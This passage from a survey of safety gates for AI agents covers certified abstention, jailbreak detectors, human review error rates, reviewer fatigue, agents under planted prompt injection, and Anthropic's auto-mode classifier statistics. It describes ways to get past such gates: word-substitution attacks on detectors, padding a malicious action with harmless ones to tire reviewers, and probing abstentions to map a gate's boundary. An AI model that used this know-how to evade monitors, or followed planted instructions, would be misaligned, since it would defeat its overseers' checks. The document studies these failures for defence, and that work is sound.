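| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

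At the widest setting, abstention cut the number of images on which attacks succeeded by more than three-quarters, but the classifier gave no answer on almost half of the ordinary images. These measurements are not certificates, because Laidlaw and Feizi only estimated each image's distance to the boundary by attacking it. Computing the exact distance is generally infeasible for a deep network. If their attack failed, they treated the image as far enough from the boundary, but a stronger attack might have succeeded. CAGE avoids this problem for written rules because it can calculate the worst case.

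They also trained networks to treat "abstain" as an additional class. One network abstained on 30.0% of ordinary images and got 1.8% wrong, compared with 7.0% for the distance rule at nearly the same abstention rate. Under attack, however, the network was wrong on 35.8%, compared with 29.2% for the distance rule.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much abstention can help robustness, even though a classifier that can abstain only has to notice an altered input, not identify it. Suppose a detector and classifier together either reject or correctly label every altered version of an image within a distance *ε*. They can then be used to build a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to *ε*/2. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches within *ε*/2 for any image that the detector accepts,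 and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image, which the detector accepts, is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most *ε* from the original, so the label must be correct.

The search may take far too long to be practical, so abstention can still save computation. But the result can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published defences and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

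### Certificates for text

Text is harder to certify than a short record. Delattre and colleagues consider smoothing infeasible for a language model that classifies whole transcripts, because text has many dimensions, consists of discrete words, and can change meaning with a small edit. Certifying text first requires a definition of distance between texts.

One option is to measure the distance between inputs using the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The preprint *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) does this for a small classifier of toxic comments, which reads one word at a time and updates eight internal numbers. Thapliyal lets every number in every word's representation change by up to *δ*, then calculates the lowest and highest final scores that could result. The example is certified if both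 scores are on the correct side of zero.

Each update also carries forward the uncertainty from earlier words. The classifier multiplies its internal numbers by a matrix *A*, and the largest sum of absolute values in any row of *A* limits how much the uncertainty can grow. If this sum is below 1, the interval settles at a finite width however long the text is. Thapliyal therefore adds a training penalty for sums above 1. The paper also presents the condition as necessary, but some matrices with larger row sums still make disturbances die out after a few steps.

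The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that Thapliyal could certify:

| Permitted change *δ* | With the penalty | Without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The remaining comments are undecided because the calculation can't rule out a change of verdict. As with CAGE, these comments are near the boundary, where the score is smaller than half the interval's width. The average score of correctly classified toxic comments was 0.14. At *δ* = 0.001, half the width was between 0.11 and 0.18 for most examples, so the method could certify only 11.8% of the toxic comments. A change of 0.0001 is smaller than the effect of a typical typo, so even the best result in the table offers little protection against edits to the text.

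Thapliyal's larger classifier, which detects jailbreaks, has no certificate because the proof covers only the small linear model. An attack that slightly changed the numerical representations of 20 harmful prompts failed on all of them. But when an attacker could replace words and observe the scores, 28 of 30 direct harmful requests got past the detector, and an attacker with full access to the model succeeded on all 30. A plain logistic regression detected jailbreaks at least as well on the three benchmarks.

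The regions that Kezins and colleagues tested have a similar limitation, since the worst point in a region may not correspond to any real prompt. Defining a region by how many parts of the text change avoids this problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), a preprint, classifies random selections of *k* parts from a prompt with *N* parts and compares how often each verdict occurs. If an attacker changes *r* parts, a selection contains none of them with probability *q* = C(*N* − *r*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*). If an attacker changes two parts of a 50-part prompt and each selection has five parts, *q* is about 81%.

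The preprint states that the leading verdict is certified if its lead is greater than 1 − 2*q*, but this condition is too weak. In this example 1 − 2*q* is negative, so any lead would qualify, even though the attacker can influence 19% of the selections and could reverse a narrow lead. Each selection that switches from the leading verdict to the runner-up reduces the lead by two selections, so the lead must exceed 2(1 − *q*), or about 38 percentage points, to hold in the worst case. Prompts with a smaller lead would have to go to a fallback.

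## Studies of gates in use: review, feedback and adversaries

A certificate for a gate covers only the gate's own decisions. When the gate abstains or blocks, a reviewer, a second model or the agent itself decides what happens next, and harmful cases can get through at that stage too.

### The false-allow rate of the whole system

The system's false-allow rate is *g* + *u* × *w*, where *g* is the share of harmful cases that the gate allows directly, *u* is the share of harmful cases it leaves undecided, and *w* is the share of those undecided harmful cases that the fallback wrongly approves. In the earlier example with the 24% review band and reviewers who wrongly approve 10% of harmful cases, the rate is 1% + 24% × 10%, or 3.4%.

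The reviewers contribute most of that total, 2.4 percentage points of it. Halving the gate's own false allows would lower the total by 0.5 points, and so would lowering the reviewers' error rate from 10% to about 8%. But the 10% was an assumption, and measured error rates are much higher.

### How often reviewers approve harmful actions

In the preprint *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the violation shows only in how the agent made the file.

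Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful actions with a conventional prompt that described only the next step. They approved 24.2% with the best interface, which quoted the user's original instruction and stated what the file contained. They also approved slightly fewer harmless actions with that interface, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Most of this improvement came from the extra facts. A plain chronological log with the same facts as the best interface brought the rate down to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the two could be due to chance. This fits the earlier point that a fallback helps only if it has information the score lacks. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses.

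Better targeting of the prompts may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 scripted actions by an assistant. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on every action. For others, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything.

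Some of these approvals may not be mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which more than 80% of each group approved and many may have wanted. Without it, the rates are 39.8% and 32.4%.

A third group in Yan's study set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions that went too far.

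The highest error rate comes from a study that Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and testers refused only six that it allowed.

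Testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. If the classifier had instead referred those commands to the testers, the system would have allowed 916 of the 1,053, or 87%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Testers might have paid more attention to a prompt marked as suspicious, though. They also worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better.

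The last column below applies each measured rate to the gate with the 24% band:

| Study and type of prompt | Harmful share of prompts | Harmful actions approved | System's false-allow rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 50% | 24.2% | 7% |
| Yan, every action | 39% | 40.3% | 11% |
| Yan, actions referred by a model | 70% | 46.1% | 12% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 55.0% | 14% |
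| Anthropic | one prompt per session | 86.4% | 22% |

A point classifier with the same scores and a threshold of 1.5 allowed 6.7% of harmful cases, and none of these reviewers would improve on that rate. But it also blocked 6.7% of harmless cases, and the reviewers would block fewer, so a fair comparison must hold false blocks equal. With the conventional prompt, the system would block 3% of harmless cases and allow 14% of harmful ones. A single threshold that blocks 3% of harmless cases allows 13% of harmful ones, so the review adds no benefit. With the best interface, the system would block 4.4% of harmless cases and allow 7% of harmful ones, compared with 10% for a single threshold that blocks the same share of harmless cases.

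This assumes that reviewers do as well on a gate's undecided cases as they did in the studies. They may do worse, because harmful cases are usually much rarer in practice than in the two preprints. The error rate was highest where harmful prompts were rarest, although the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

### Workload and fatigue

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best interface. At those speeds, reviewing the 598 of 10,000 cases that the abstaining gate in the first section left undecided would take 2.7 or 5.5 hours. The data can also change during the review. In the tests of CAGE, scores could drift past the declared limit within about 10 seconds, so a gate may need to check the record again after a person approves it.

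Cutting the number of prompts does not save a proportional amount of time. The model in Yan's study reduced prompts from 18 to 10 (44%), but participants spent only 16% less time on them, probably because the prompts it removed were the easy ones.

Reviewers also get worse as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates how this affects a gate, using a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, escalating everything lets 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions lets 42% through. Above 64%, escalating more actions adds more mistakes by the tired reviewer than it prevents by the gate.

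The preprint acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue it assumes and is not a finding about real people. Unlike the imaginary reviewer, Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, so reducing the number of prompts would not have prevented most of their errors.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones. In the same simulation, a gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A gate that escalated 26% of routine actions never let it through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

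Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a preprint, analyses 290 reports about how agents handle files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a preprint on software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that the user never considered.

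According to Anthropic's more recent figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

### The price of an escalation

A gate can look almost error-free if its designers count only outright denials. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) show this in the preprint *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, using gates that could grant, deny or escalate requests to use a resource. One gate, which escalated whenever its confidence was below 0.95, denied only 0.005% of legitimate requests but escalated 75.7% of them.

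Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore report denials and escalations separately, and combine them only after choosing a price *λ* for an escalation, relative to a cost of 1 for a denial. The total cost is the denial rate plus *λ* times the escalation rate, both measured on legitimate requests. Like Chow's cost of abstaining, the price determines how often the gate should abstain. The table compares three of their gates, with costs per 100 legitimate requests:

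| Gate | Denied | Escalated | Cost at *λ* = 0.001 | Cost at *λ* = 0.12 | Cost at *λ* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalates below 0.95 confidence | 0.01% | 75.7% | 0.1 | 9.1 | 75.7 |
| Escalates below 0.7 confidence | 1.6% | 30.4% | 1.7 | 5.3 | 32.0 |
| Never escalates | 7.7% | 0% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Each of the three gates is best at one of these values of *λ*. Among all the designs that granted at most 2% of illegitimate requests, the best choice changed five times as *λ* rose from 0 to about 0.21. Above that value, a gate that never escalates was best. Sarghaleh and Hazrati decline to recommend a single design because they have no data on how long an escalation takes.

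These figures come from a synthetic policy that the researchers wrote, so they illustrate the calculation rather than the performance of real gates. In the preprint, the researchers also tested a conformal gate on two policies derived from real organisations. The gate met a target of granting at most 1% of illegitimate requests, but it denied 70% of legitimate requests under one policy and 22% under the other. It could only grant or deny, so people whose legitimate requests were denied would have had to get access another way.

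### How agents respond to a blocked action

Blocking an action can also change which actions the agent proposes next. Ray tested this by running AgentDojo, the benchmark used earlier for static calibration, with a live gate. A 7-billion-parameter agent worked through 949 episodes in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data it read. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the gate stopped calls with high scores.

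| Judge | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 91% of the attacks, but mainly by stopping most of the agent's calls. Stopping calls at random, at the same rate in each group of tasks, would have prevented about 69% of attacks if each attack needed one call and the agent never retried. The gate with the larger judge stopped far fewer calls, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the groups.

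With the smaller judge's gate, the agent completed roughly 70 fewer tasks. About 57 of these were in the 560 office-work episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The gate stopped 85% of calls in those episodes and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray reran the other 389 episodes and compared them one by one to see whether the gates also caused attacks. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that an agent whose call is stopped takes a different route and may follow a planted instruction that it would otherwise have ignored or never reached.

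Chance could account for some of these cases. The ungated agent fell for 45 attacks in the first run of these 389 episodes and 38 in the second, because the model did not always give the same output for the same input. A second ungated run would therefore have produced some successful attacks that the first one lacked. Measuring how many attacks a gate causes would require comparing the gated run with this variation between ungated runs.

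The theoretical reason for testing with a live gate does not depend on these counts. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have the same error rates. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new harmful action. Recordings made without a gate contain no blocks, so they are the same for both systems, and an operator cannot tell which system it has however many recordings it analyses.

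A small retry model shows how much an agent's response to blocking can matter. The agent's first proposal gets either a high or a low score. It has an 80% chance of being harmful if it scores high and a 20% chance if it scores low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low. The second proposal has a 60% chance of being harmful if the first scored high and a 2% chance if the first scored low.

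A gate that stores the first score can treat these proposals differently. It can keep unsafe episodes to 5% while blocking an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold.

Static tests also failed to predict live results. Gemma-2-9B was the reference judge in Ray's static comparison, but in live tests on two groups of tasks it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds. On banking tasks, it stopped up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes. Ray also found that altering the text shown to a judge could make it miss more harmful cases.

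### What visible abstentions reveal

An outsider can learn something about the gate from an abstention. In the preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) uses the example of a fraud filter that may send 30% of transactions to review, either those closest to its threshold or a random selection.

Reviewing the transactions closest to the threshold works better than random review against an outsider who knows the threshold and tries to stay just on the permitted side. Every such attempt is reviewed, whereas random review would let 70% of them through. But an outsider who doesn't know the threshold can learn from each review that the transaction was close to it, which random reviews would not reveal.

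Gaikwad proves that an outsider can need far more queries to reconstruct the boundary when the gate abstains at random than when it abstains near the boundary. To bring the reconstruction error down to *ε*, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/*ε* under random abstention in the worst case, but only to log(1/*ε*) under abstention near the boundary. Making the error ten times smaller then takes ten times as many queries under random abstention, but only a fixed number of extra queries under abstention near the boundary. The advantage of random abstention can disappear when the gate uses a single score, as in the fraud filter, because ordinary "accept" and "reject" answers already reveal the threshold quickly.

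The preprint also reports tests in which an outsider needed up to 200 times fewer queries than with a published method that used only the classifier's labels. In those tests, each label came with the nearest input on the other side of the boundary, which reveals much more than an abstention does.

Random abstention loses most of the benefit of review. In the bell-curve example, abstaining on a random 24% of cases would lower the gate's own false-allow rate only from 6.7% to 5.1%, while abstaining in the band around the threshold lowers it to 1%. Gaikwad considers having the gate follow the random rule for some queries and the boundary rule for the rest, but any such mixture weakens one defence to strengthen the other.

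Another coarse response is to give the same answer for a block and an abstention, as the gate of Delattre and colleagues does. An outsider can then still find the edge of the allowed region, but not where the undecided band ends and the blocked region begins. Honest users, however, no longer learn that a reviewer might approve their case. Limiting repeated attempts also restricts what an outsider can learn, but only if the outsider can't start again under another account.

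People may also respond to abstentions by improving. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who faces a series of increasingly hard tests. A pass moves the person up a level, a failure moves them down, and an abstention leaves them where they are. The person can improve or merely appear to improve, which takes less effort. If the levels rise in small enough steps, honest improvement can benefit them more in the long run. The result concerns people who want a favourable decision for themselves, so it may not apply to an attacker who wants one harmful action to succeed.

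### Published error rates for a deployed gate

Anthropic's reports on auto mode give separate error rates for the gate and its fallback. The gate is a quick filter that answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the fallback is a second pass in which the same model reasons before deciding.

| Test cases | Error | Quick filter alone | Filter and second check |
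|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | False allows | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | False allows | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The filter allows 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions and passes the other 93.4% to the second check. The whole system allows 17%, so the second check must wrongly approve about 11% of the dangerous actions it receives. But it also removes about 95% of the filter's false blocks.

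In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning about the same text may not settle what the user meant, but asking the user could, if they read the question.

Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier, because users can usually undo them. The sum therefore needs a third term for the share of harmful actions that bypass the gate. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a preprint that tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher false-allow rate than Anthropic had reported and attributed much of it to unchecked file edits. According to a secondary summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace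 Human Review?*, the system allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Ordinary requests are presumably clearer than the test requests, so both rates should be lower in everyday use.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. It reports that after these changes the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of planted instructions, no attack succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so the gate could have lowered the success rate only slightly.

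Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

The reports contain less about escalation. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but Anthropic does not give the share of sessions in which this happens. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the gate is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

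A second check changes some of the gate's decisions but does not bound how often the final ones are wrong, so it is also not a certificate. An operator could get one by running both stages on a calibration set. For example, auto mode's results on the 1,000 generated attempts would put its false-allow rate below about 7% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts from the same generator. An agent's real mistakes may differ from these, as the 17% rate on real actions suggests.

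Anthropic's reports give no certified false-allow rate for auto mode, and the certified gates in the other studies ran on benchmarks or policy files rather than in live use. In one of these studies, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* by Wang, Xie and colleagues, several language models discuss a question. The system acts on their answer only if a lower bound on its chance of being correct is high enough, and otherwise defers to a person. It acted on up to 84% of cases and was right on up to 96% of those, but it mostly deferred on the hardest datasets. Its bound on wrong actions holds only if similar discussions have similar chances of being right and the system's short numerical summary of each discussion leaves out little that matters.
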